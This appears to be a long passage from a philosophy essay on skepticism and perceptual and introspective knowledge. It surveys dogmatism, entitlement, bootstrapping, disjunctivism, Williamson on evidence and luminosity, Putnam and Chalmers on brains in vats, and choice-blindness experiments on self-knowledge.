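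He calls such justification immediate. A driver who sees the needle on E and believes that the tank is empty lacks it. She may make no conscious inference, but her justification still depends on what she knows about fuel gauges. Immediate justification can be lost. If a ticker tape ran along the bottom of the agent's visual field with the message that she was a brain in a vat, she would need an independent way to rule that out before she could keep trusting her eyes. A skeptic who merely describes the possibility that she is a brain in a vat has given her no evidence of this kind.

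One objection is that what people see depends on what they already believe. Someone who thinks she is looking at a carrot is likely to see it as more orange than she otherwise would. Pryor replies that sunglasses also affect how things look, but they don't justify anyone's beliefs about color. Likewise, a background belief can shape an experience without helping to justify the resulting belief.

If dogmatism is right, premise 3 is false when "grounds" means reasons the agent has in advance. But dogmatism alone does not settle whether she knows that her experience is veridical. Pryor thinks that undefeated perceptual justification ordinarily gives knowledge, but he does not work out how. He also believes that she would have this justification however unreliable her experiences were. The twin in the vat therefore has as much justification as the agent in the kitchen, and something else must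 explain why only one of them has knowledge.

An experience gives immediate justification only for believing what it represents, such as that there is a light ahead or something solid underfoot. The agent's experience represents a cup, not its own accuracy, so she needs some other justification for believing that it is veridical.

### A right to trust

Some philosophers say that the agent is *entitled* to trust her senses without evidence that they are working. Graham and Pedersen observe in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* that two philosophers, Crispin Wright and Tyler Burge, have shaped this idea. Wright and Burge mean different things by "entitlement".

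In his half of Wright and Davies (2004), *On Epistemic Entitlement*, Wright begins with a gap in the skeptic's reasoning about dreams. If an agent performs a test to find out whether she is dreaming, the result can't be better evidence than her grounds for thinking that she really performed the test and didn't dream it. So it seems that she can never acquire evidence that she is awake. The skeptic concludes that she has no warrant for dismissing the possibility that she is dreaming, but this follows only if all warrant consists of evidence. Wright thinks that some warrant consists in a right to trust.

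Such trust can be rational, he argues, because no inquiry could begin without it. Someone who counts the books on a shelf and gets 26 takes for granted that her memory is working and that no books are appearing or disappearing as she counts. She could check these things, but each check would take further things for granted. He proposes that a person may trust a presupposition of an inquiry if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would depend on further presuppositions that were no more secure, and so on without end. An agent who is trying to find out the color of a cup may therefore trust that she is not dreaming, since that presupposition meets both conditions.

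The conditions do not entitle an agent to trust just anything. Someone who predicts horse races by rolling dice presupposes that the dice are a good guide, but she could easily collect evidence that they aren't, and in doing so she would rely on presuppositions more secure than her faith in the dice.

The trust also has to be more than a working assumption. *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (Wright 2014) describes a man who needs to measure a table but has only a tape measure whose accuracy is in doubt. He can reason that he may as well use it, because he has nothing better. But while he is undecided about whether the tape is accurate, he can't rationally believe the measurement it gives. Likewise, an agent who was undecided about whether her eyes were reliable couldn't rationally believe what they showed her about the cup.

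Wright does not think this kind of entitlement answers every skeptic. It allows the agent to dismiss the possibility that she is dreaming or is a brain in a vat, but not a more basic doubt about whether there is a material world at all. She has no idea how to begin checking whether there is one, so the problem is different from an endless series of checks. In Wright and Davies, he only sketches a further entitlement to deal with this doubt, and he worries that it might also entitle people to believe in wood spirits and ectoplasm.

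A more pressing difficulty is what Wright calls leaching. If all our knowledge rests on things that we merely trust, it is hard to see why it should be any better than trust. We run a risk in trusting that we are awake, so we seem to run the same risk in believing that the cup is red, and knowledge is supposed to exclude such risks. Wright replies that the risk does not spread to the belief about the cup. The agent's eyes may in fact be giving her excellent evidence about the cup, and the risk spreads instead to her belief that they are giving her such evidence. She can therefore know that the cup is red, but she can't know that she knows it; she is only entitled to claim that she does.

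This is a considerable concession, and *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that Wright's reply does not settle the objection. The concession is especially damaging here because someone who asks whether her experience is veridical is asking about what Wright's agent takes on trust. An agent who wants to know only about the cup may not care whether she knows that she knows. On Wright's account, it is reasonable for an agent to believe that her experience is veridical, but it is not clear that she knows it is.

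Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins object that Wright's entitlements are merely practical. In their view, the usefulness of trusting our senses does not answer the skeptic, who asked whether we have any reason to think them accurate. Wright replies that practical reasons differ according to the goals they serve. If trusting our senses serves the goal of having true beliefs, then our reason for trusting them is epistemic, though it is not evidence.

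He sees that this may not be enough. He imagines a demon who offers to teach him powerful new methods of proof if he can bring himself to believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, before anyone has proved it. Believing the conjecture would lead him to many truths, yet something would still be wrong with the belief. One could ask why trusting one's eyes is any better. One difference is that the demon's bargain would work just as well if the conjecture were false, while trusting one's eyes leads to true beliefs only if one's eyes are fairly accurate. That makes the trust less arbitrary, but it gives no reason to think that they are accurate.

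### Entitlement and reliability

In *Entitlement*, Burge uses "entitlement" to mean warrant that does not depend on reasons. His main example is a small child who sees that something is red. The child knows it is red but has no idea what an illusion is, and could not entertain a skeptical scenario, let alone argue against one. Burge thinks adults don't need an argument either. Conceiving of a way she could be wrong doesn't give someone a reason to think she is wrong, so she may ignore the possibility that she is a brain in a vat. He calls the view that we lack warrant for rejecting skeptical scenarios "purest philosophical affectation".

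Unlike Pryor, Burge holds that nobody has this warrant unless the process that formed her belief is reliable. He argues that warrant helps make a belief knowledge, so it can't be what prevents the belief from being knowledge. But a belief formed unreliably can't be knowledge, so if a person could have warrant *by* forming her belief unreliably, her warrant would be what prevented it from being knowledge. A dogmatist can reply that justification consists in responding sensibly to one's experiences, and that the twin does this as well as anyone. Burge grants that there is such a notion of justification but thinks it concerns blame and responsibility, not what puts people in touch with the world.

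Burge measures reliability in the environment that is normal for the person's perceptual system, so his entitlements depend on facts that the agent can't discover by reflection. Wright wants to answer the skeptic, so he looks for entitlements that the agent can establish by reflection. A lifelong brain in a vat may therefore have Wright's entitlement to trust its experiences but not Burge's.

### Easy knowledge

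Dogmatism and entitlement views both seem to make some knowledge too easy to get. Suppose the agent has never tested her color vision. She looks at a cup and comes to believe that it is red. She then notices by introspection that she seems to see a red cup. From these two beliefs, she concludes that her experience of the cup's color is accurate. She does the same with nine more cups, finds that her experience was accurate all ten times, and infers that her color vision is reliable.

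Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. Burge traces the objection to Richard Fumerton, and mentions later versions by Vogel, Stewart Cohen and White. The procedure is plainly worthless as a test. Suppose the agent's eyes are faulty and make many white cups look red:

| Actual color of the cup | Color she seems to see | Color she believes the cup to be | Result she records |
|---|---|---|---|
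| Red | Red | Red | Accurate |
| White | Red | Red | Accurate |
| Blue | Blue | Blue | Accurate |
| White | Red | Red | Accurate |

Her record is perfect because she uses the same eyes to find out what color each cup is and what color it seems to be. But if she could know each cup's color without evidence that her eyes were reliable, it is hard to say where her reasoning goes wrong. She knows how the cups look to her, her deductions are valid, and people often infer from a long run of successes that something works.

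Burge thinks the argument goes wrong at its last step, the inference to reliability. He imagines someone who believes, perhaps after reading a census, that Istanbul has more people than Vienna. She notes that she believes this and that it is true, and counts it as a success. After doing the same with thousands of her other beliefs, she concludes that she is a reliable believer. This reasoning is as bad as the reasoning about color vision, although her belief about the cities rests on ordinary evidence and not on any entitlement. In both cases the person checks her beliefs only against those same beliefs. White asks what could explain the long run of successes in the color case if not reliable color vision. Burge answers that the person was bound to get a perfect score, whatever her eyes were like. To get evidence of reliability, she would need an independent way to find out the colors of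 the cups.

This is a good reply about reliability, but it doesn't address the step that matters most here, from "the cup is red" and "I seem to see a red cup" to "my experience has the color right". Burge accepts that step. He thinks that a person who knows a surface is red can deduce, and so come to know, that it is not some other color under misleading light. In his view, this seems too easy only to people who expect the deduction to explain what is wrong with skepticism, which it doesn't have to do.

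Burge even allows a short argument for the reliability of a particular belief. An agent believes that the cup is red and judges that her belief is warranted. Burge holds that we can know without empirical evidence that warranted perceptual beliefs come from reliable processes, so she can conclude that this one did. He grants that the argument gives her no new evidence about her eyes and would not satisfy anyone who doubted them. It only makes explicit what she accepted when she judged her belief warranted. A person with bad eyes could follow the same steps in good faith and reach a false conclusion.

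Suppose, though, that a friend asks the agent whether a red lamp is shining on the cup, and she replies that it can't be, because the cup is red. Her reply doesn't settle the question. Burge would say that her argument may fail to persuade her friend but still give her knowledge. That is plausible when nobody has asked about lamps. But an agent who wonders whether her experience is veridical is in her friend's position, because she is asking the question herself. Burge would still let her trust the cup's appearance if she has no reason to suspect a lamp. She may then know the answer without being able to say anything that would settle the question.

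Wright reached a different diagnosis after changing his mind. He used to say that the agent's visual evidence that the cup was red was no evidence that it wasn't a white cup under a red lamp. Aidan McGlynn argued to him that this can't be right. Let P be "the cup is red" and Q be "the cup is not a white one lit to look red".

1. Evidence for P is also evidence for "P or Q".
2. P entails Q, so "P or Q" is true in exactly the same situations as Q.
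3. Therefore evidence for P is also evidence for Q.

Wright now accepts the conclusion but denies that the new evidence makes Q more credible. In his view, the look of the cup is good evidence of its color only because the agent already had a right to trust that no lamp was making it look a different color. Her confidence in Q therefore can't rise above the level that this trust justified. He compares her to a mathematician who has proved a theorem and then hears from a less able colleague who says he has proved it too. The colleague's report gives her more evidence for the theorem but doesn't justify any more confidence in it.

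This fits White's result that the experience can't make the lamp less probable, and it explains what is wrong with bootstrapping, starting with the first cup. The agent gets evidence that her experience is veridical, but looking at the cup and deducing never improves her position. So whether she knows this depends on how good her initial trust was, not on anything she did afterward.

### Whether an entitlement is a ground

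A defender of premise 3 could say that entitlements don't refute it, because an entitlement is itself a ground for ranking scenarios. An agent who is entitled to trust her eyes may dismiss the red lamp scenario in favor of the ordinary morning, but not the reverse, so something makes it right to rank the ordinary morning first.

This seems correct even for dogmatism. Pryor says that experiences give immediate justification for believing in hands, but not for believing in demons or dreams. So he too treats the scenarios unequally, and the match is favored because the agent's experience represents a cup rather than a lamp or a demon. For Wright the ranking rests on what inquiry requires, and for Burge on the reliability of perception. All three deny that the agent must have her own reasons for the ranking, but none gives us grounds to deny that some fact must make it correct.

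If the premise is saved in this way, it demands very little. An entitlement also doesn't order the scenarios in the way that knowledge requires. Suppose the lamp is off one morning and nobody has told the photographer's housemate about the lamp. She has no reason to suspect one, and her eyes are reliable in normal conditions, so she seems to have whatever Pryor, Wright and Burge require for warrant. Yet she doesn't know that her experience has the color right.

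Burge allows for such cases by saying that a true belief with this kind of warrant is knowledge only if there is no Gettier problem. To define that problem, we seem to need distance or normality again. Entitlement may explain why the agent doesn't have to argue that the lamp is off before trusting her eyes, but something else has to explain why she lacks knowledge if the lamp is often on.

### Seeing as evidence that excludes error

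Premise 2 depends on the idea that the agent and her twin have the same things to go on. John McDowell thinks this is a mistake. He says we tend to assume that because a person can't tell a deceptive appearance from a genuine one, experience must give her only what the two have in common. He proposes instead that when it appears to someone that there is a red cup, *either* this is a mere appearance *or* the fact that there is a red cup is making itself manifest to her. This view is called disjunctivism, after the "either ... or". If the agent is in the good case, what she has to go on includes the fact that the cup is red, which can't hold in any skeptical scenario about the cup's color.

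Pritchard develops this into a theory of reasons. In good conditions, the agent's reason for believing that the cup is red is that she *sees that* it is red. This reason combines two features usually found in different theories. It guarantees that the cup is red, because nobody can see that something is so if it isn't so. She can also know by reflection that it is her reason, as internalists require. If she knows that she sees that the cup is red, she can deduce that her experience represents the color correctly.

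Heather Logue defends naive realism, a related view about what experiences are. On this view, seeing a cup fundamentally consists in perceiving the cup itself, and a hallucination consists in something else. This is a form of the metaphysical disjunctivism that Brogaard describes, and it does not settle what reasons a person has. Someone could hold that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of state but justify the same beliefs, or that they are the same kind of state but the person who sees still has a better reason because of how her state relates to the world.

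Pritchard's combination seems to let an agent learn the color of a cup by reflection alone, since she can know by reflection that she sees that the cup is red, and this entails that the cup is red. Pritchard answers that the agent got her reason by looking at the cup. Reflection only makes her aware of a reason she already has, so her knowledge of the color still comes from looking.

Another worry is that she can't tell by sight whether the cup is red or is white and lit by a red lamp. Pritchard distinguishes being able to *discriminate* between two possibilities from having reasons that *favor* one of them. The agent, like the zoo visitor, can have such reasons without being able to discriminate. Her reason favors the red cup as strongly as a reason can, because it entails that the cup is red.

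A disjunctivist accepts that the twin would offer the same reason and be wrong to do so. She can say that the twin's failure shows only that people are sometimes mistaken about their reasons, and that it does not weaken the position of the agent, who is not mistaken. That reply is consistent but unlikely to satisfy anyone moved by Stroud's complaint.

### Evidence as knowledge

Timothy Williamson reaches a similar position without relying on a theory of perception. He identifies a person's evidence with everything she knows. If the agent knows that the cup is red, that fact is part of her evidence, and it rules out the possibility that the cup only looks red because of the red lamp. The twin lacks this evidence because she does not know that her cup is red. She believes that she knows it, so she is wrong about what her evidence is.

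Williamson argues that a contradiction follows from assuming that an agent has the same evidence in any two situations she can't tell apart. Many philosophers make this assumption because they find it hard to believe that a person could be wrong about her own evidence. Suppose a kitchen slowly grows dark over an hour, and the agent can't tell how it looks at any one second from how it looks at the next. On the assumption, she has the same evidence at the first second as at the second, the same at the second as at the third, and so on for all 3,600 seconds. So she has the same evidence at the end of the hour as at the start. But she can easily tell a bright kitchen from a dark one, so the assumption is false.

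This argument removes a natural reason for believing premise 2, but it doesn't show that the premise is false. A skeptic can grant that a person's evidence may change too slowly for her to notice, and still think that two lives that match in every detail from the inside provide the same evidence. Williamson would answer that the skeptic must now give a reason to think so, which seems fair, since most people would say that the agent's evidence includes facts about her kitchen.

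A more serious objection is that, on Williamson's account, the fact that the cup is red is part of the agent's evidence because she knows it, so it can't explain how she comes to know it. Williamson doesn't use it to explain this, since he also requires knowledge to be safe. The photographer's housemate fails that condition even when the lamp is off, so the cup's redness is not part of her evidence, and nothing else in her evidence rules out the lamp. In a kitchen without a photographer, the cup's redness is part of the agent's evidence and rules out the lamp.

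Disjunctivists must also explain the two kitchen cases. They must say either that the housemate doesn't see that the cup is red, although she is looking straight at it in good light, or that she sees that it is red but doesn't know it. Either way, the difference between her and the agent in the safer kitchen is how easily the lamp could have been on. So someone who denies premise 2 may still need the conclusion of the three-premise argument, because an agent can have evidence that excludes error only if error is already remote.

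### Vats in which most beliefs are true

Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain that had always been in a vat could not think that it was a brain in a vat. He began with an ant that crawls across sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never had anything to do with him. Putnam thought that words and thoughts, likewise, are about a thing only if the thinker has the right connection to it. The twin's word "cup" has no connection to cups. If it refers to anything, it refers to whatever in the machine regularly gives her experiences as of cups. When she says "there is a cup on the table", the machine is usually in the relevant state, so what she says is usually true.

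By the same reasoning, her word "vat" does not refer to the vat that holds her brain. If she said "I am a brain in a vat", she would be speaking about something in the program, and she would be wrong. A person who is not in a vat would also be wrong to say it. Putnam concluded that the sentence is false whoever says it, and that we can know this just by thinking.

The agent may accept all this and still be uneasy. She knows that the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false when she says it, but to conclude that she is not in a vat, she also has to know what the sentence means, and that depends on whether she is in one. Thomas Nagel objected that if Putnam is right, a person in the vat merely lacks the concepts to think the truth about her situation. That would make her situation worse, and it would not reassure someone who wonders whether she is in the same situation.

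Chalmers avoids this difficulty because he doesn't try to prove that we are not in vats. Avnur points out that Chalmers uses concepts that a lifelong brain in a vat would share with us, so both we and it can consider the possibility of being in a vat. Chalmers argues that to be a table is to play a certain role in the world's structure and in causing experience. If the agent has always been in a vat, something in the computer plays that role, so it is a table. The skeptic says the agent doesn't know that there are tables unless she knows she is not in a vat, but Chalmers replies that there are tables either way.

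There are other arguments for the same conclusion. Donald Davidson thought that most of a person's simplest beliefs, correctly interpreted, would be true whatever caused them. J. J. Valberg held that if you are dreaming of a table, there really is a table in your dream, and your belief is about that table.

If veridicalism is right, the lifelong vat is a match. On Chalmers's account, the twin's experience of the cup is accurate in much the same way as the agent's. On Putnam's, the two experiences represent different things, so we have to judge each by whether it accurately represents its own object. Either way, the agent would not need to rank the lifelong vat as remote to know that her experience is veridical.

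### What veridicalists still don't know

Avnur grants veridicalism for the sake of argument but denies that it helps against skepticism. An ordinary skeptic says, "I don't know whether there is a table here, because I might be a brain in a vat," while a veridicalist says, "I know there is a table here, but I don't know whether it is a vat-table." Both admit they don't know whether a computer is causing their experiences. They agree on which situations they might be in, and disagree only about which of them to describe as containing a table.

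He illustrates this with an invented word. Suppose the skeptic calls whatever causes her table experiences a "tabby", as long as it behaves roughly as people expect a table to. She already accepts that something of this kind exists, so she now knows that there are tabbies. According to the veridicalist, tables are tabbies. The skeptic has therefore come to know everything about the world that the veridicalist knows just by making up a word.

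A veridicalist may reply that we should count what people actually believe, and that most people believe in tables and have never heard of tabbies. If veridicalism is right, many of these ordinary beliefs are knowledge. Avnur answers that people are also disposed to believe that their tables are not ideas in a demon's mind or products of a machine that has enslaved humanity. On the veridicalist's account, they don't know these things. He also thinks that the original worry was how little we know about the world, and that we can't change that by reinterpreting our beliefs so that they are easier to make true.

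Another reply is that ignorance about what tables ultimately are is ordinary scientific modesty. People once didn't know that water is H₂O, and nobody thinks their ignorance supported skepticism. Avnur objects that those people could investigate water, whereas if we can't know whether we are in a vat, we can't investigate what tables ultimately are, because the machine could have planted all the evidence. He compares our position to that of someone who doubts that other people are conscious. If a philosopher persuaded her that other people have minds but added that minds might not be conscious, she would describe her worry differently but still have it.

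Avnur's objection is strong against anyone who offers veridicalism as a complete answer to the skeptic, but it has less force for an agent who asks only whether her experience is veridical. If her experience represents only a red cup on a table, and the thing in the computer really is a red cup on a table, then the experience is veridical whatever else she doesn't know. The objection applies if her experience also represents the cup as solid and in a space outside her, in a sense that no computer file could satisfy. Whether it applies therefore depends on how much an experience represents, which philosophers dispute. Avnur would add that if experiences represent so little, knowing that one of them is veridical is not much of an achievement.

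Even if Chalmers is completely right, most skeptical scenarios remain. A person whose brain has only just entered the vat can still be wrong about cups, and so can the victim of one of Dogramaci's one-off scenarios. The red lamp scenario also remains, because a simulated kitchen can contain a simulated white cup under a simulated red lamp. The twin can then be wrong about the color of her cup, just as the agent can. Both need some ground for discounting the lamp, whatever cups are made of.

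## When the state is about the agent's own mind

An agent can be wrong about a cup's color because a lamp can change how the cup looks to her. It is harder to see what could mislead her about her own pain. Her pain and her judgment that she is in pain are both states of her own mind, and she doesn't seem to need light, eyes or anything else to get from the pain to the judgment.

The state is now a judgment about the agent's own mind, so in a skeptical scenario she makes the same judgment but cannot tell that it is false.

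For some judgments about one's own mind, skeptical scenarios are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate, who trusts her mother but believes the opposite because her therapist told her so. In *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, Silins calls a judgment introspective only if a person makes it about her own mind in a way that nobody else could use. Kate's judgment doesn't meet this condition, because other people could also rely on the therapist's word. Whether introspective judgments also have skeptical scenarios depends on what they are about.

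### Thoughts that make themselves true

Nobody can judge "I am hereby thinking that water is wet" without thinking that water is wet, because that thought is part of the judgment. The lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) explain that Burge models such judgments on Descartes's "I am thinking" and calls them self-verifying. If a demon made an agent form this judgment, he would also make her think that water is wet, so the judgment would still be true.

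Premise 2 of the three-premise argument is that nothing the agent has to go on excludes the skeptical scenarios. It fails here because nobody can build a scenario in which she makes this judgment and is wrong. She can therefore dismiss the possibility of error without ranking scenarios by how remote they are.

A judgment that cannot be wrong isn't necessarily knowledge. Someone who picks a correct sum by tossing a coin cannot be wrong about that sum, but she doesn't know it. Anthony Brueckner doubts that self-verifying judgments amount to knowledge. His doubt relies on the idea, familiar from Putnam's brain in a vat, that a person's surroundings help determine what her thoughts are about. Suppose there were a planet just like Earth, except that its lakes contained twater, a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. If someone secretly moved the agent back and forth between the planets,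 leaving her on each long enough to pick up the local concepts, she would sometimes judge that she was thinking about water and sometimes that she was thinking about twater. She would be right every time, but she could not tell the two thoughts apart, so perhaps she would not know which she was having.

Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* supports this doubt with an argument about memory. If the agent later learns about the switches, she will not be able to tell whether yesterday's thought was about water or twater. If she knew yesterday and has forgotten nothing, she should still know today. We can stipulate that she has forgotten nothing, so Boghossian concludes that she never knew.

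According to the lecture notes, this argument seems to prove too much. One weak point is that, in the version Boghossian uses, each switch replaces her old concept with a new one, so today she cannot think the thought she had yesterday. She may have lost her knowledge along with the concept, which is not what people ordinarily mean by forgetting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* sets out Burge's own explanation of why these judgments are knowledge, which appeals to critical reasoning. A person who examines her reasons has to know what they are, and Burge thinks this entitles her to her judgments about her own thoughts. Christopher Peacocke suspects the reverse, that such judgments can play a part in critical reasoning only because she is already entitled to them. The entry adds that for someone who has never left Earth, twater thoughts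 are normally an irrelevant alternative that she can properly ignore. So if knowing a thought requires telling it apart from similar ones, even a judgment that cannot be false may count as knowledge only if some alternatives are remote.

Also, very few judgments are self-verifying. Boghossian points out that "I believe that writing requires concentration" and "I fear that writing requires concentration" can each be false. "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" can be false too, since a person can make that judgment without having had the thought a moment earlier. He considers knowing what one has just thought to be a central case of self-knowledge, and Burge's model doesn't cover it. The model also doesn't help an agent who wonders whether she is angry or in pain.

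### Judgments that contain the experience

Gertler (2012), in *Renewed Acquaintance*, argues that some judgments about sensations are similarly secure. If you pinch yourself and attend to the feeling, you can judge that *this* quality is present in you now, where "this" picks out the feeling itself. According to Gertler, the feeling is part of how things seem to you, not just a cause of it. By contrast, when you point across a room at a man who seems to be drinking a martini, he causes it to seem to you that such a man is there, and something else could have caused the same impression.

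On this view, which Gertler calls the acquaintance approach, some introspective judgments are tied directly, not just causally, to what makes them true. Their justification depends only on the person's conscious states at the time, and it is stronger than the justification for any judgment about the world that lacks these features. If the agent suspected that a demon was making her seem to see a table, she would no longer be justified in believing there was a table. But even if a demon caused a pinching feeling in her, she would still be right to judge that she had it.

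Gertler allows that people can be wrong about their sensations. She discusses a well-known case in which a blindfolded student at a fraternity initiation hears that someone is about to cut his throat with a razor. He feels an icicle against his skin and cries out, apparently believing that he is in pain. If he is not in pain, his expectation has made the sensation seem different from what it is. As a remedy, Gertler proposes that the agent believe as little about her experience as she can without suspending judgment entirely, so that her expectations no longer affect how it seems to her. When Gertler tries this with a pinch, she finds it nearly impossible to doubt that the feeling has the quality it seems to have.

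But for a moment, the student may also have found it impossible to doubt that he was in pain. He wasn't being cautious, but even a cautious agent could think she had set her expectations aside when one of them was still influencing her judgment. Her judgment would then lack the direct tie without her noticing. Caution also limits what she can claim. "This quality is present" is hard to get wrong partly because she isn't claiming that the quality is pain.

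Schwarz, in *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty*, suggests that the student may only have misclassified his sensation, without being wrong about the sensation itself. Similarly, someone can know exactly what gnocchi are made of and still be wrong about whether they count as pasta. A person would be uncertain about her experience itself only if she could not rule out scenarios in which she was having a different one. Schwarz thinks that someone reading at her desk can conclusively rule out that she is on an ordinary skiing trip, with snow in front of her and wind in her face.

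François Kammerer, who denies that phenomenal experiences exist, replies that people are extremely confident about such things but not absolutely certain. Schwarz himself is unsure about small differences. For example, he doesn't find it obvious that a person can rule out feeling very slightly warmer than she actually does.

### A slowly warming morning

Timothy Williamson used small differences of this kind to argue that almost no mental state is always knowable to the person in it. He calls a condition *luminous* if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that she is. Feeling cold seems as likely as any condition to be luminous.

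Suppose the agent wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so that whenever she is in a position to know it, she does know it. The change is too gradual for her to notice any difference from one millisecond to the next. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, lays out the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

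1. At dawn the agent feels cold.
2. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. At noon she does not feel cold.

Step 2 follows from the assumption that feeling cold is luminous, given how hard she is concentrating. Steps 1 and 2 imply that she knows at dawn that she feels cold. Step 3 then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later, and step 2 implies that she knows that too. If dawn is at six, repeating this reasoning 21.6 million times implies that she still feels cold at noon, which contradicts step 4. Steps 1 and 4 are part of the story, so either step 2 or step 3 is false. Williamson rejects step 2, which means that at some point in the morning she feels cold without being in a position to know it. The same argument works for a pain that slowly fades.

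The argument resembles the puzzle about baldness, in which losing one hair never seems to make a man bald. But step 3 is the claim that if she *knows* that she feels cold at one moment, she will feel cold at the next. It doesn't cover moments when she feels cold without knowing it. Williamson defends step 3 by appealing to safety. If the feeling were about to stop within a millisecond, she could easily have been wrong about it, since she can't detect such a small change.

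Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, objects that safety rules out false beliefs in nearby cases, but allows feelings to change. If someone stopped believing that she felt cold exactly when she stopped feeling cold, she would never have a false belief about it, and she could know that she felt cold for as long as she did. This match would be no accident if feeling cold and believing that one feels cold were connected by their nature. Berker thinks that the argument relies on an unsupported assumption that they are not, and that defenders of luminosity have no reason to accept it.

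Srinivasan replies that a safe belief must stop on time both on this morning and on other mornings that could easily have happened. On some of those other mornings, she says, the belief would outlast the feeling, which is an empirical claim about human dispositions. She also defends a version of the argument that uses degrees of confidence instead of outright belief and is meant to work even if feeling and belief are closely connected.

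Srinivasan's claim about human beings is plausible, because nothing suggests that our beliefs keep up with our feelings to the millisecond. Ramachandran, in *Anti-luminosity*, thinks that Williamson's argument fails but still concludes that people do not always know *whether* they feel cold.

The agent can still know at dawn that she is freezing, because she would have to feel much warmer for her judgment that she feels cold to be wrong. Late in the morning, feeling slightly warmer would make that judgment wrong. If remoteness is distance from the actual situation, a judgment about a plain sensation can depend on remoteness just as a judgment about a cup does. This is consistent with the acquaintance approach, which claims only that *some* introspective judgments are especially secure.

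### Explaining one's own choices

People make bigger mistakes about their emotions and motives. In a passage that Silins quotes, Schwitzgebel recalls his wife telling him he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He sincerely looks for anger in himself and finds none, but he thinks he is usually wrong on such occasions because his wife reads his face better than he introspects.

The most famous evidence about motives comes from a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. As philosophers usually describe the experiment, people chose between identical stockings, favored the ones on the right because of their position, and said they chose them because they were silkier or smoother. Silins points out that the paper gives no examples of the reasons people offered, so they may have told the experimenters that they chose at random. Nisbett and Wilson also doubted that position was the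 real cause, and mentioned that people may have preferred whichever stockings they saw last.

Experiments on *choice blindness* provide clearer evidence. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then gave them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. On three trials, he used a card trick to give them the *other* photograph. People noticed the switch immediately on about 13% of these trials. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included people who said afterward that they had suspected something.

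Many who missed the switch gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. One participant said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) repeated the experiment in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled it again while explaining their preference. The researchers had secretly switched the contents of the jars. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

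A person who misses a switch may only have forgotten what a face looked like, which is not a mistake about her own mind. The explanations people give after a switch are better evidence of such a mistake. The participant who cited earrings seems to have been sincere, but earrings cannot have attracted him to the woman he chose, who wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues found little difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations given after a switch and those given after an ordinary trial. This supports premise 2, since a person who gives a false explanation may have no evidence that it is false.

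However, the detection rates don't measure how often ordinary explanations are false. When nobody has switched the photographs, the features a person mentions may really be what attracted him. Such switches are also rare outside laboratories, so an agent could reasonably treat that source of error as remote. She should worry more about how easily people came up with a reason that had played no part in their choice, since they could presumably do this without an experimenter's help.

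### Deception about introspection itself

If a person can make up a reason and take herself to be reporting it, she may also be wrong about whether she is introspecting at all. Silins illustrates this with the student and the icicle. Suppose the student believes he is in pain, and also judges by introspection that this belief came from introspection. If it did, he made an introspective mistake about his pain. If it came instead from what he had heard about the razor, as someone who thinks introspection is infallible could say, he made an introspective mistake about how he formed the belief.

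One reply is that people cannot introspect how their beliefs came about. Silins finds this too restrictive. Someone who consciously reasons her way to a conclusion seems to know that she reached it by reasoning, and she doesn't need the kind of evidence that an observer would.

Silins also discusses an experiment by Brian Wansink and colleagues (2005), who gave some people soup in bowls that secretly refilled as they ate. These people ate 73% more than people with ordinary bowls, but estimated that they had eaten about as much and rated themselves about as full. Silins infers that they probably felt fuller than the others, and judged their hunger by looking at the bowl. An observer could have judged their hunger the same way, so they were not introspecting, though they would presumably have said they were.

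Alternatively, the sight of the bowl may have changed how full they *felt*, in which case they may have introspected accurately. Silins considers this less likely, because beliefs and expectations usually have much smaller effects on experience. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment measured how full people felt only by asking them. Silins also warns that critics have found serious problems in much of Wansink's other work, though he knows of no direct challenge to this experiment.

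He then asks whether a skeptic could use such cases to show that nobody ever knows she is introspecting. That would take more than people sometimes being wrong about whether they are introspecting. Readers can still come to know from a newspaper that there has been an earthquake, even if the paper occasionally misspells names.

The skeptic could say that people are too often wrong about whether they are introspecting, but the soup experiment supports this only for hunger. Studies of made-up explanations do not help the skeptic much, because a person can introspect and still reach a false conclusion. She can also introspect by drawing an inference, as when she imagines getting no call on her birthday, realizes that she would be disappointed, and concludes that she is hoping for one. Even if people are unreliable about whether they are introspecting their hunger, they may know that they are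 introspecting it when they are starving, just as someone surrounded by counterfeit $100 bills can still know that she is holding a penny.

Silins considers another skeptical strategy, adapted from John Doris's work on responsible action. Doris argues that we must rule out any hypothesis that would make us wrong, at least if it has some real probability and matters in practice. Silins thinks this requirement is too strong. Someone with a pineapple allergy can know that her chewing gum doesn't taste of pineapple without knowing that it contains no allyl hexanoate, the compound that would give it that taste, because she has never heard of the compound. The skeptic could instead require people to rule out only hypotheses that they *know* to be incompatible with their beliefs, but then the argument would apply only to people who have read the research.

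This is a good answer to Doris, but premise 1 of the three-premise argument requires only that the agent be able to *discount* such hypotheses. The person chewing gum can presumably do that, and something must make it proper for her to do so.

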